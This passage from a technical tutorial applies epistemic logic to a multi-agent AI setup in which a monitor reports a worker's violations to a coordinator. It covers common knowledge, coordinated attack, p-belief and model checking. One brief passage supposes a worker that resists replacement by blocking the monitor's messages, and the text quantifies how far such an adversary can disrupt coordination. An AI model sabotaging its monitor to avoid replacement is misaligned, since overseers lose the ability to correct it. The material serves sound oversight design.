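If the channel is unreliable, the model needs three events. In $d$ the monitor sends its report and it arrives, in $x$ the monitor sends the report but it is lost, and in $n$ no message is sent. Both $d$ and $x$ have the precondition $K_mf$, and $n$ can again happen in any world. The monitor cannot tell $d$ from $x$, because it sends the report in both. The coordinator cannot tell $x$ from $n$, because it receives nothing in either. The worker cannot tell any of the three apart. The updated model has five worlds.

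| World | *f* | Monitor cannot rule out | Coordinator cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s_1,d)$ | true | $(s_1,d), (s_1,x)$ | $(s_1,d)$ |
| $(s_1,x)$ | true | $(s_1,d), (s_1,x)$ | $(s_1,x), (s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ |
| $(s_1,n)$ | true | $(s_1,n)$ | $(s_1,x), (s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ |
| $(s_2,n)$ | true | $(s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,x), (s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ |
| $(s_3,n)$ | false | $(s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,x), (s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ |

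Suppose the report arrives, so that $(s_1,d)$ is the actual world. The coordinator knows *f* and knows that the monitor knows it. But the monitor cannot rule out $(s_1,x)$, where the coordinator has heard nothing, so $K_mK_cf$ is false. This does no harm if the coordinator is the one that has to act on the report, but it matters if the monitor's next action depends on the coordinator's knowledge. For example, suppose the monitor may delete its copy of the entry only if the coordinator knows about the violation. By Moses's principle, the monitor then needs $K_mK_cf$ to delete the copy, so it has to keep it.

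To solve this problem, the coordinator can send an acknowledgement over the same unreliable channel for every report it receives. This is a second update, again with three events: the acknowledgement arrives ($r$), it is lost ($y$), or none is sent ($o$). Events $r$ and $y$ have the precondition $K_cf$, and $o$ has the precondition $\neg K_cf$. The coordinator cannot tell $r$ from $y$, and the monitor cannot tell $y$ from $o$. The update produces six worlds, because $(s_1,d)$ splits into two and the other four worlds each continue with $o$. At $(s_1,d,r)$ the monitor can rule out every other world, so it knows that the coordinator knows *f*, and it may delete its copy. However, the coordinator cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so $K_cK_mK_cf$ is false.

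The monitor and the coordinator still lack common knowledge of *f*, because a path of worlds that one or the other cannot tell apart still leads to a world where *f* is false:

$$(s_1,d,r) \sim_c (s_1,d,y) \sim_m (s_1,x,o) \sim_c (s_3,n,o).$$

Before any message, the shortest such path had one step, since the coordinator could not tell $s_1$ from $s_3$. The report lengthened it to two steps, and the acknowledgement lengthened it to three. Each further acknowledgement adds a step but never breaks the path, so no number of acknowledgements is enough.

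*On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) works through a similar exchange, in which Wellington writes to Blücher at Waterloo that he wants to attack at dawn. It uses belief where the logging example uses knowledge. Until Blücher's reply arrives, Wellington is wrongly convinced that Blücher has received nothing. Leaving the sender unsure is more realistic for a channel that usually works.

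### Mistakes in the event model

The product update is mechanical, but writing the event model takes judgement. Baltag and colleagues admit that it is often difficult to turn an informal description of an event into a formal one. In one of their variants of the muddy children, C dozes off and wakes to what looks like the middle of a joint confession by A and B, who can see that she suspects them. They found from the model that it is not common knowledge that C suspects that A knows he is muddy, although they had expected it to be. For all C knows, all three children are muddy. In that case A would still think that he might be clean, and that C might be looking at his clean face and not suspecting that he knows he is muddy. The last of several versions of their model has five possible events.

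Leaving out an event is as serious as leaving out a possible world, such as the one with a forged log entry. If the designer forgets the private channel, the model keeps its original three worlds. In all three, the worker knows that the coordinator does not know *f*, but this is false once the monitor has used the channel.

An agent may also fail to consider an event that the designer did include. In another variant, while C sleeps, A and B tell each other that they do not know whether they are muddy, and from this each works out that they are. C does not suspect that they have spoken, so the actual world is no longer among those she considers possible, and the model describes belief instead of knowledge. When A and B later announce that they know, the update deletes every world that C considered possible. With no worlds left, she believes every statement, including contradictions. A designer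 who sees this in a model should reconsider what the agent would conclude from such a surprise.

A wrong precondition is harder to notice. Suppose the designer gives the monitor's private report the precondition *f* instead of $K_mf$. The update then keeps the pair $(s_2,e)$, where the monitor has seen an empty log but reported a violation. The monitor can rule out $(s_3,n)$ because it knows that it sent a report, and $(s_3,e)$ does not exist because *f* is false at $s_3$. So at $(s_2,e)$ the monitor has learned *f* from its own report.

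The same mistake can make a model omit what the listener learns. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob each hold a red or a white card and see only their own. Ann says, "We do not both have white cards." If the precondition is only that her statement is true, three of the four possible deals remain. But Ann can know it is true only if her own card is red, so requiring that she know it leaves only two deals, and Bob learns the colour of her card.

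Questions have preconditions too. The encyclopedia describes a conference chair who has forgotten whether he accepted a certain paper but knows that his secretary has phoned everyone whose paper he rejected. When the paper's author asks him whether he knows the decision, he realises that the secretary did not phone this author, so he must have accepted the paper. An agent can likewise reveal something by asking another agent for information.

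The models of the logging example also assume that the agents share the event model. The worker knows that the private channel exists, the monitor knows that the worker knows this, and so on. If an agent may be wrong or unsure about how the channel works, the designer has to add events for the possibilities that agent considers, and the model can grow quickly. In an example from Baltag and colleagues, C only pretends to sleep and suspects a whispered exchange, while A and B think she noticed nothing. A single update then expands the model from seven worlds to 24.

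### Built-in memory and clocks

If an agent can tell $s$ from $t$, it can still tell $(s,e)$ from $(t,e')$ after the product update. The update therefore gives every agent perfect recall, whether or not the designer wants it. For example, consider the clean-up job that empties the log. De Haan and van de Pol allow events to have postconditions, which are basic facts that the event makes true or false, so we can model the job as a single event that everyone notices, with the postcondition $\neg l$. All three resulting worlds have an empty log, but the monitor can still tell the world that came from $s_1$ from the other two, so in that world it still knows *f*. DEL therefore overstates what a monitor without perfect recall knows, and it would do the same for a language-model agent whose earlier messages no longer fit into its context window. For similar reasons, standard DEL cannot represent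 an agent that changes its mind. To model this, logicians rank the possible worlds by plausibility and let new information change the ranking.

DEL also assumes synchrony. Each update adds one event to every world, so all agents always know how many events have occurred. A worker that cannot see the monitor's messages still knows that a step has passed in which the monitor may have sent one. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (Renne, Sack and Yap, 2014) removes this restriction by adding to both models a relation that links each world or event to the one before it. An agent can then be unsure, or wrong, about how much time has passed. *Reasoning about knowledge and messages in asynchronous multi-agent systems* (Knight, Maubert and Schwarzentruber, 2017) uses separate operators for sending and receiving a message.

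### Choosing between DEL and runs

DEL is the better choice when there are few events and the question is which agents noticed which events. The designer can change a single detail, such as whether the worker sees the monitor open the log, and recompute the result. An event model also contains no assumptions about what the agents knew beforehand, so it can be reused for different starting situations. But each update can multiply the number of worlds by the number of events. Starting from $|W|$ worlds, $k$ updates of $|E|$ events each can produce up to $|W|\cdot|E|^k$ worlds.

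For a long or repeating protocol, a system of runs is usually more practical. Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, generate such a system from a protocol, which determines what each agent does, and a context, which describes the network and the possible outside inputs. The designer writes a rule such as "resend until an acknowledgement arrives" once, whereas in DEL the same rule needs a new update for every round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Miller and Moss that no computable list of axioms is complete for a logic in which announcements can repeat any number of times.

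Runs also make it easier to account for what agents learn from silence. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message at every time step until she learns $\varphi$, messages take at most $b$ steps, and Bob knows all this. If Alice learns $\varphi$ at time $t$ and stops sending, then by time $t+b$ Bob knows that she knows it. This follows from the protocol in a system of runs, whereas in DEL the designer has to put it into the preconditions by hand, as with the precondition $\neg K_mf$ for a monitor that reports every entry.

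A designer can also combine the two approaches. Renne and colleagues describe a version of DEL that keeps a copy of the model from before each update and links every new world to the one it came from. The model therefore includes its own history, and agents that started with perfect recall still have it. In the logging example, DEL works well for asking what a guilty worker can find out about the monitor's report. If the monitor can forget entries or has no clock, runs are the safer choice, because they let the designer decide what goes into each local state.

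## Common knowledge: when it is needed, why it may be out of reach, and what can replace it

When the monitor reports a violation over an unreliable channel, each acknowledgement adds a level of knowledge about what the other agent knows, but no number of acknowledgements gives the monitor and the coordinator common knowledge. A few levels are enough for many tasks. Agents that act in a fixed order need one level per agent. For the muddy children puzzle, Halpern and Moses show that $k$ muddy children can work out their own state if $E^k$ holds of the fact that someone is muddy, where $E^k$ means "everyone knows" repeated $k$ times, but not if only $E^{k-1}$ holds.

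No finite number of levels of "each knows that the other knows" is enough when two agents must act at the same moment or not at all. Suppose that after a violation the monitor must shut the worker out and the coordinator must start a replacement. If only the monitor acts, the work stops, and if only the coordinator acts, two workers change the same files. The designer therefore requires that neither agent ever do its part without the other.

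### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists know this requirement from a story that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

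Halpern and Moses prove that in any correct protocol for this problem, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Let $\psi$ be "both generals are attacking now". Since a correct protocol never lets one general attack alone, $\psi$ is a necessary condition for each general's attack. By Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle, each general therefore knows $\psi$ when he attacks, so

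$$\psi \to E\psi$$

is true at every point of the system. That includes all the points that the generals cannot rule out, so each general also knows that the other knows $\psi$, and the same step can be repeated without end. In the drawing of dots and lines, no line leads from a point where both attack to a point where they do not. The proof uses nothing about armies, and it applies equally to the monitor and the coordinator when they make the switch.

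### Removing the last message

The messenger cannot supply this common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call communication "not guaranteed" when it is always possible that no further message will arrive, and an agent that receives nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time. They find that, under these conditions, the same facts are common knowledge at time $t$ in a run where messages have arrived as in a run with the same starting situation and clock readings where none has.

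The proof removes the messages one at a time, starting with the last.

1. Suppose the last message to arrive before $t$ went to the coordinator. The monitor has received nothing since then, so it cannot rule out a run in which this message was lost.
2. If a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is. Whether the fact is common knowledge therefore depends only on the monitor's local state, which is the same in both runs. So the fact is common knowledge in both runs or in neither.
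3. The new run has fewer messages. Repeating the argument leads to a run with none.

If no message arrives, the generals do not attack, so in that run it is not common knowledge that they are attacking. It follows that their attacking is not common knowledge in any run, and the only correct protocols are those in which nobody ever attacks. The same proof works if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time.

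Because the proof keeps the clock readings fixed, it does not rule out plans that depend only on the clock. If all agents can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, and a designer can program the monitor and the coordinator to make the switch at five every day. But these two agents cannot use unreliable messages to make the switch depend on something only one of them has seen, such as a log entry.

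### A message that is certain to arrive

Even a reliable channel may not be enough to create common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) gives an example in which a message always arrives after either one or two seconds, and the recipient does not know when it was sent. Suppose the monitor sends such a message to the coordinator at time $s$.

| Time | What is true from then on |
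|---|---|
| $s+1$ or $s+2$ | The coordinator knows that the monitor sent the message |
| $s+2$ | $K_mK_c(\text{sent})$ |
| $s+3$ | $K_mK_cK_mK_c(\text{sent})$ |
| $s+4$ | $K_mK_cK_mK_cK_mK_c(\text{sent})$ |

At $s+2$ the monitor is sure that its message has arrived. But the coordinator may have received it only at that moment, and for all the coordinator knows, the monitor sent it just one second earlier and is not yet sure. The coordinator can't know that the monitor is sure until one second after receiving the message. The monitor must allow for the latest possible arrival, so it can't know that the coordinator knows this until $s+3$. Each further pair of knowledge operators takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many pairs, so they never reach it. If the delay were uncertain by only a millisecond, each pair would take a millisecond, but they still wouldn't reach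 it.

The obstacle here is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If every message took exactly two seconds, it would be common knowledge on arrival that the monitor had sent it. A shared, exact clock also solves the problem if the monitor writes the sending time in the message. Two seconds after that time, both agents know that the message has arrived, and each knows that the other knows.

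Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to a general property of common knowledge, which is that every member of the group learns of it at the moment it arises. When a fact becomes common knowledge, all the members' local states must therefore change at the same instant. If there is always some uncertainty about when agents start running and how long messages take, the agents can never gain common knowledge that they did not have at the start. The same is true of people, since the muddy children do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant. In dynamic epistemic logic, his announcement does produce common knowledge, but only because the update changes every agent's information in a single step.

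Some critics argue that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, because if any member of a group has the slightest doubt that a fact is common knowledge, then it isn't, and real agents always have some doubt. For new facts in physical systems, their conclusion agrees with what Halpern and Moses prove. But whether a fact is common knowledge in a *model* depends on which runs the designer includes, and leaving some out can be harmless. Suppose agents work in numbered rounds and never receive a message from the wrong round. The designer can then model each round as if it began simultaneously for everyone, because no agent will ever observe anything that contradicts this. Halpern and Moses call such an assumption *internally knowledge consistent*.

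The assumption can still cause trouble if something outside the agents' view happens during the short time when they are not synchronized. The sites of a distributed database record a transaction at slightly different times, and their records disagree during the interval, which Halpern and Moses call a "window of vulnerability". Two workers could likewise change the same file in the second between the coordinator's action and the monitor's. The designer therefore has to decide how long a gap the task can tolerate.

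### Allowing a gap between the actions

Halpern and Moses define several weaker states for tasks that can tolerate a gap. They start from another way of describing common knowledge, as a state $X$ in which everyone knows both $\varphi$ and that the group is in state $X$:

$$X \leftrightarrow E(\varphi \wedge X).$$

Several statements satisfy this equation, and common knowledge of $\varphi$ is the one that all the others imply. Replacing $E$ with a weaker operator gives a weaker kind of common knowledge.

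**Common knowledge within an interval** replaces $E$ with "each member knows it at some moment in an interval of $\delta$ seconds that includes the present". This is enough for actions that must happen within $\delta$ seconds of each other. A broadcast channel provides it if all recipients get each message within $\delta$ seconds of one another, even if nobody knows exactly when. The designer has to guarantee that limit, and a channel with no limit on delays cannot produce this kind of knowledge. Reasoning about it takes more care, because when facts can change, a group can have this kind of knowledge of both $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ in the same interval.

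**Eventual common knowledge.** $E$ becomes "each member knows it at some time during the run". This suffices if the only requirement is that when one agent acts, the other acts sooner or later. It can be attained over a channel that eventually delivers every message, but the designer gives up any deadline. If messages can be lost, it cannot be attained: the only protocols that guarantee that a second general will eventually join the first are again those in which nobody attacks. Even in a run where every messenger happens to arrive and the acknowledgements go on forever, eventual common knowledge does not hold, although every finite level of "everyone will eventually know" does, so the equation is a stronger condition than all the finite levels together.

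**Timestamped common knowledge.** Now $E$ becomes "each member knows it when its own clock shows $T$". Suppose that messages take at most two seconds and that the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. The monitor sends a message saying that it is sending at 12:00:00 and that the message will have arrived by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When its own clock shows 12:00:03, each agent can act on the message, knowing that the other can do so when its clock shows the same time. This is ordinary common knowledge if the clocks agree exactly, and common knowledge within an interval of one second if they differ by up to a second. A round number can serve as the clock reading, so agents can agree to act "at the end of round 2" even if they finish the round at different times.

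Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the traditional definition itself is at fault, because it demands simultaneity, which has little to do with what people want from common knowledge. They attach each agent's knowledge to a local event, meaning an event that the agent always recognises when it happens. Let $\psi_m$ be the event that the monitor sends a message and $\psi_c$ the event that the coordinator receives it. Write $K_{i@\psi_i}\varphi$ for "$\psi_i$ happens at some time in this run, and whenever it does, agent $i$ knows $\varphi$", and $E_{@\psi}\varphi$ if this is true of every agent in the group. Then

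$$C_{@\psi}\varphi \text{ is true if and only if } E_{@\psi}\varphi,\ E_{@\psi}E_{@\psi}\varphi,\ E_{@\psi}E_{@\psi}E_{@\psi}\varphi, \ldots \text{ are all true.}$$

When the monitor sends the message, it knows that the coordinator will know, on receiving the message, that the monitor knew the fact when it sent the message, and so on. In a model without time, this is the same as ordinary common knowledge.

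The condition for obtaining it is that the events *co-occur*, which means that in every run either all of them happen or none does. If the monitor sends its message only when there has been a violation, and every message arrives, then the violation is common knowledge between the monitor as it sends and the coordinator as it receives. This holds whether the message takes two seconds or, as in one of Gonczarowski and Moses's examples, seven to eight hours by carrier pigeon.

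This may be all the designer needs for the switch. The monitor shuts the worker out when it sends the message, and the coordinator starts the replacement when the message arrives. In every run both actions happen or neither does, and since the monitor acts first, two workers never run at once. The drawback is that work pauses for one or two seconds.

Co-occurrence requires guaranteed delivery, and Gonczarowski and Moses show that highly reliable delivery is not enough. Their definition also works best for facts that do not change during the run. If the monitor reports on Monday that the worker is idle today and the message arrives on Tuesday, the two agents can have this kind of common knowledge and still disagree about whether the worker is idle "today".

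Gonczarowski and Moses test their definition on a family of games in which each of two players must start an attack before its own deadline and a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. In one game, a single message is enough. In another, the message's delay is so uncertain that the first player must wait for a confirmation. In a third, the second player has to report "I'm alive!" without having heard anything. Among strategies that rule out failed attacks, the same one is nevertheless optimal in every game. Each player passes on everything it knows and attacks as soon as it takes part in common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and both players will meet their deadlines.

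### The electronic mail game

If messages can be lost, the alternative is to accept some risk. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that this can be harder than it seems. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) gives a version of his game with simple numbers that also fits the monitor and the coordinator. The switch is needed with probability ½, and only the monitor finds out whether it is. An agent that waits gets 0. If the switch is needed and both agents make it, each gets 1. An agent that makes the switch in any other case gets −2.

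If the switch is needed, the monitor's computer automatically sends the coordinator a message. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives, and every message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Eventually a message is lost and the exchange stops. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides what to do.

| Agent | Messages it sent | What it must consider | Most it can expect from switching |
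|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0 | The switch is not needed | $-2$ |
| Coordinator | 0 | With probability 10/11 the monitor sent nothing and waits | $-19/11$ |
| Monitor | 1 | With probability 10/19 its message was lost and the coordinator waits | $-11/19$ |
| Coordinator | 1 | With probability 10/19 its reply was lost and the monitor waits | $-11/19$ |

Each row relies on the one above it. A monitor that has sent one message and received no reply thinks it slightly more likely that its message was lost than that the reply was. If its message was lost, the coordinator has sent nothing and will wait, so the monitor waits too. The same reasoning applies to a coordinator that has sent one message, to a monitor that has sent two, and so on. After any number of messages both agents wait, even when both are certain that the switch is needed and each is certain that the other is certain too.

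Without the automatic replies, the agents would do better. Suppose the monitor sends one message and makes the switch, and the coordinator makes it if the message arrives. The monitor's expected payoff is then $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.7$, and the coordinator is sure to get 1 if it receives the message, so neither has a reason to act differently. The replies make this plan fail because a monitor that receives no reply starts to doubt that its message arrived. A designer who writes both programs can have them ignore the replies, but agents that decide for themselves using all their information may not ignore them.

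Lederman finds it absurd to predict that the players will always wait, and he reports that Rubinstein did too. In experiments with close variants of the game, people often choose the risky action after only a few messages. Lederman blames the proof's assumption that it is common knowledge that both players are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff. Each step from one row of the table to the next uses another level of this common knowledge.

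To show that dropping it is enough, he adds a type of player who takes the risky action after sending a single message, although the calculation is against it. Suppose the coordinator has sent one message and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the monitor is of this type. Suppose also that every type of monitor makes the switch after sending two messages. The probability that the monitor makes the switch is then

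$$\tfrac{10}{19}\cdot 0.6 + \tfrac{9}{19} = \tfrac{15}{19},$$

and the coordinator can expect $\frac{15}{19} - 2\cdot\frac{4}{19} = \frac{7}{19}$ from making it too. That is more than the 0 it gets from waiting, so a rational coordinator makes the switch. Lederman shows that the players can believe in each other's rationality to any finite number of levels and still coordinate in this way.

In his similar account of coordinated attack, the generals have never met, and each takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless, or that the other thinks this of him. Rational generals can then attack without common belief that they will. He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a technical assumption that makes models easier to work with, and that these paradoxes do not show that people need common knowledge to coordinate.

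This account convincingly explains why people manage to coordinate, and it may also apply to language-model agents, which have no common knowledge of how the others reason. It is much less useful to a designer who needs a guarantee. Halpern and Moses's theorem assumes only that the protocol never lets one agent act alone in any run, and it assumes nothing about rationality. Lederman's model of the generals includes a world in which one of them attacks alone, and that possibility allows the others to attack without common belief. If such a world is unacceptable, the theorem still applies.

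### Common p-belief

A designer who can accept a known risk can use *common $p$-belief*, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. A statement is common $p$-belief in a group if every member believes it with probability at least $p$, every member believes with probability at least $p$ that they all do, and so on without end.

A single message without replies produces common 0.9-belief. Suppose the monitor has sent its message and the coordinator has received it. The coordinator is certain of this, and the monitor gives it a probability of 0.9. So whenever the message has been sent and has arrived, both agents give this fact a probability of at least 0.9, which makes it common 0.9-belief. The argument has the same form as the proof for the generals, with "gives a probability of at least 0.9" in place of "knows".

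How high $p$ must be depends on what is at stake. With the payoffs of the electronic mail game, making the switch is worthwhile if

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0,$$

that is, if $p$ is above 2/3. A channel that delivers 90% of messages is good enough. If a failed switch cost 20 instead of 2, $p$ would have to be above 20/21, and the monitor would need a better channel or would have to send more copies.

When the replies are automatic, some agent in the chain always ends up assigning a probability of only 9/19 to its last message having arrived. So for any $p$ above 9/19, it never becomes common $p$-belief that the switch is needed, however many messages arrive. This limit is well short of 2/3. Ten levels of certainty can therefore help coordination less than a single unacknowledged message.

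Common $p$-belief requires the designer to know the probabilities. If messages are lost independently with probability 0.1, the monitor can send three copies and reduce the chance of acting alone to 0.001. But if the channel fails for minutes at a time, all three copies may be lost together. If someone is deliberately blocking messages, there may be no probability to use.

### When an adversary chooses which messages are lost

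A worker that wants to avoid being replaced might be able to interfere with the channel. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study how well agents can do in this case if they are allowed to toss coins. Each agent starts with an input of 0 or 1 and must output 0 or 1 after $R$ synchronous rounds, in which every agent sends everything it knows to all the others. An adversary chooses the inputs and decides in advance which messages get through, but it cannot see the coin tosses. The requirements are:

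- If any agent has input 0, every agent outputs 0.
- If all have input 1 and every message arrives, every agent outputs 1.
- Whatever the adversary chooses, the probability that the agents' outputs differ is at most $\varepsilon$.

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published an algorithm for this problem in 1996. One agent draws a secret number $k$ uniformly at random from 1 to $R$ and includes it in its messages. Each agent also tracks its *information level*, which starts at 0. An agent reaches level 1 when it has heard from every other agent, directly or through others, and level $n+1$ when it knows that every other agent has reached level $n$. At the end, an agent outputs 1 if it knows that all inputs are 1, knows $k$, and has reached at least level $k$. Otherwise it outputs 0.

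Suppose two agents both have input 1 and run for ten rounds. The adversary lets all messages through for four rounds, lets only one of the two messages through in the fifth, and blocks everything after that. One agent ends at level 5 and the other at level 4. Both output 1 if $k$ is 4 or less, and both output 0 if $k$ is 6 or more. They disagree only if $k$ is 5, which has probability 1/10. The adversary can choose where to separate the agents, but it has to guess $k$ to make them disagree, so the error for $R$ rounds is $1/R$.

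Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that an agent $i$ is at level $n$ exactly when

$$K_iE^{n-1}\varphi \wedge \neg K_iE^n\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ describes the inputs. The algorithm therefore replaces common knowledge with knowledge to a finite depth, and it works because the adversary does not know which depth will count.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also show that no algorithm can do better. They raise Varghese and Lynch's lower bound on the error $\varepsilon$ from $1/(R+1)$ to $1/R$, which the algorithm achieves. Their proof starts from a run in which all inputs are 1 but no message arrives. An agent in this run cannot rule out that another agent has input 0, so its probability of outputting 1 must be 0. In the run where every message arrives, that probability must be 1. A chain of runs connects the two, and in each step some agent cannot tell the neighbouring runs apart, so its probability of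 outputting 1 stays the same. Within a single run, two agents' probabilities can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, or they would disagree too often. Along the chain, the first agent's probability can therefore rise at most $R$ times, by at most $\varepsilon$ each time, so $R\varepsilon \geq 1$.

Against an adversary, the agents therefore need 1,000 rounds to reduce the error to one in a thousand, while three copies of a message were enough against independent losses. Restricting the adversary may greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If at least one message must get through in every round, as in a model of shared memory that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider, the lower bound on the error falls to a constant times $3^{-R}$. A designer may therefore gain more by making one channel hard to block than by adding rounds.

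### Agreeing on a probability

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents who start from the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If the probability each of the agents now gives to some event is common knowledge, then the two probabilities are equal, even if the agents have different evidence.

Suppose an alarm has four equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 4, and the worker is at fault in 1 and 4. The monitor can tell whether the explanation is one of the first two or the last two. The coordinator can tell only whether it is number 4. The true explanation is number 1.

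| Latest announcement | Explanations that remain | Monitor's probability of fault | Coordinator's probability of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Coordinator: "1/3" | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monitor: "1/2" | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At the start, each agent knows the other's probability, and they still disagree. But the two probabilities are not yet common knowledge, because the coordinator cannot rule out explanation 3, under which the monitor would not know the coordinator's probability. When the coordinator announces 1/3, it rules out explanation 4. If explanation 3 were true, the monitor would now be certain that the worker is not at fault, so the monitor rules out explanation 3 by repeating 1/2. The coordinator then changes its probability to 1/2, even though the monitor has never said what it saw.

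The proof of the theorem uses all the worlds that can be reached from the actual one by following the lines. The monitor's information divides these worlds into sets, and the monitor cannot tell apart the worlds within a set. If its probability for the event is common knowledge, the event has that probability in each set, and therefore in all the reachable worlds together. The same is true of the coordinator's probability, and since the reachable worlds are the same for both, the two probabilities must be equal. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the theorem for their own definition too, so agents can reach agreement over a channel with uncertain delays.

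Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that the agents can agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by exchanging on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ bits. For example, they can come within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9 by exchanging on the order of 1,000 bits, which is very little for two language models. Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, although the standard method, in which agents take turns announcing their current probabilities, sometimes needs almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits.

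Agreeing on what to do can take longer than agreeing on probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents that tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of their probabilities. These agents can exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in games where little communication is necessary. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the complexity analysis of agreement to people and AI systems.

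Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior and honest announcements. Two copies of one model might nearly share a prior, but a person and a language model probably do not. The theorem also concerns only probabilities, so agents that agree on how likely the worker is to be at fault may still want different things to happen to it.

### Choosing the weakest sufficient condition

The table lists the weakest of these states that suffices for each kind of coordination, and what the designer must provide to reach that state.

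| Type of coordination | Weakest group knowledge that suffices | What the designer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts on a fact | That agent's knowledge of the fact | A message or observation that reaches it |
| Agents act in a fixed order | Nested knowledge, one level for each agent | A chain of messages, or known time limits |
| Agents act at exactly the same moment, and never alone | Common knowledge | A shared exact clock and dated messages with a limit on delays, or a schedule fixed in advance |
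| Agents act at the same clock reading or in the same round | Timestamped common knowledge | Clocks or numbered rounds, and a limit on delays |
| Agents act within $\delta$ seconds of each other | Common knowledge within an interval of $\delta$ seconds | Delivery to all agents within $\delta$ seconds of each other |
| If one agent acts, the others do so sooner or later | Eventual common knowledge | Guaranteed delivery, with no limit on delays |
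| Each agent acts at an event of its own, such as sending or receiving | Common knowledge tied to those events | Events that always happen together or not at all |
| Agents act together, with a known risk that one acts alone | Common $p$-belief, with $p$ set by the payoffs | A channel with a known rate of loss |
| Agents choose the same output although an adversary blocks messages | "Everyone knows" to a secret random depth of at most $R$ | $R$ rounds and coin tosses that the adversary cannot see, for an error of $1/R$ |
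| Agents give an event the same probability | Common knowledge of each other's probabilities | A common prior and honest announcements |

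## Checking a knowledge condition by computer

After deriving a knowledge condition, a designer still has to check whether the system meets it. A person can check a model with three worlds by hand, but a protocol with several agents and rounds of messages needs a *model checker*, a program that takes a model and a formula and returns whether the formula is true, either at one world or throughout the model. The result holds only for that model, and a trained agent is hard to model because it has no readable program.

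If the model is a list of worlds, the checker starts with the innermost part of the formula. To evaluate $K_wK_mf$ in the logging example, it first marks the worlds where $f$ is true, $s_1$ and $s_2$. It then marks the worlds where $K_mf$ is true. Only $s_1$ qualifies, because at $s_2$ the monitor cannot rule out $s_3$. Finally it looks for worlds where the worker can rule out everything except $s_1$, and finds none. Each step passes once over the worlds and the lines between them, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula.

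The model can be too large to check world by world. Suppose there are 30 workers, each with its own log that obeys the same law as before. Each worker contributes three possibilities, so the model has $3^{30}$ worlds, or about 200 trillion. A checker that visited a million worlds per second would need more than six years for a single pass. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, call this the state explosion problem, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables even though the program describing the system is short.

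### The logging example without a list of worlds

A symbolic model checker never writes the list. It works with the short description instead. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, describe a format called a *knowledge structure*, which has three parts. For the logging example they are

- a vocabulary of basic facts, $V = \{f, l\}$,
- a law that every possible state obeys, $\theta = l \to f$,
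- the facts that each agent observes: $O_m = \{l\}$ for the monitor, $O_w = \{f\}$ for the worker and $O_c = \emptyset$ for the coordinator.

A state is any choice of which facts are true that obeys the law. Here, this gives the same three worlds as before. An agent cannot distinguish two states if the facts it observes have the same values in both.

A formula about knowledge now reduces to a formula about basic facts. Write $\|\psi\|$ for the reduced form of $\psi$. The rule for knowledge is

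$$\|K_a\psi\| = \forall (V \setminus O_a)\,(\theta \to \|\psi\|).$$

The agent knows $\psi$ if the law implies $\psi$ for all values of the facts the agent does not observe. Applying $\forall x$ to a formula means joining two copies of it with "and", one with "true" substituted for $x$ and the other with "false".

The monitor does not observe $f$, so

$$\|K_mf\| = \forall f\,\big((l \to f) \to f\big).$$

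If $f$ is true, the formula in brackets is true. If $f$ is false, $l \to f$ becomes $\neg l$, so the whole formula becomes $\neg l \to \text{false}$, which is equivalent to $l$. Both results have to hold, so "the monitor knows $f$" reduces to $l$, meaning that the monitor knows about the violation exactly when the log has an entry.

For the nested condition, the worker does not observe $l$, and $K_mf$ has already become $l$:

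$$\|K_wK_mf\| = \forall l\,\big((l \to f) \to l\big).$$

The formula is true when $l$ is true. When $l$ is false, the law holds automatically, so the formula becomes "true implies false", which is false. So "the worker knows that the monitor knows $f$" reduces to false, and no state satisfies it.

The same rule reduces $K_m\neg f$ to false, which confirms that the monitor can never use the log to clear a worker. The rule also makes assumptions easy to test. For example, if someone can forge entries, the law no longer holds, so $\theta$ becomes "true" and $K_mf$ becomes $\forall f\,(f)$, which is false.

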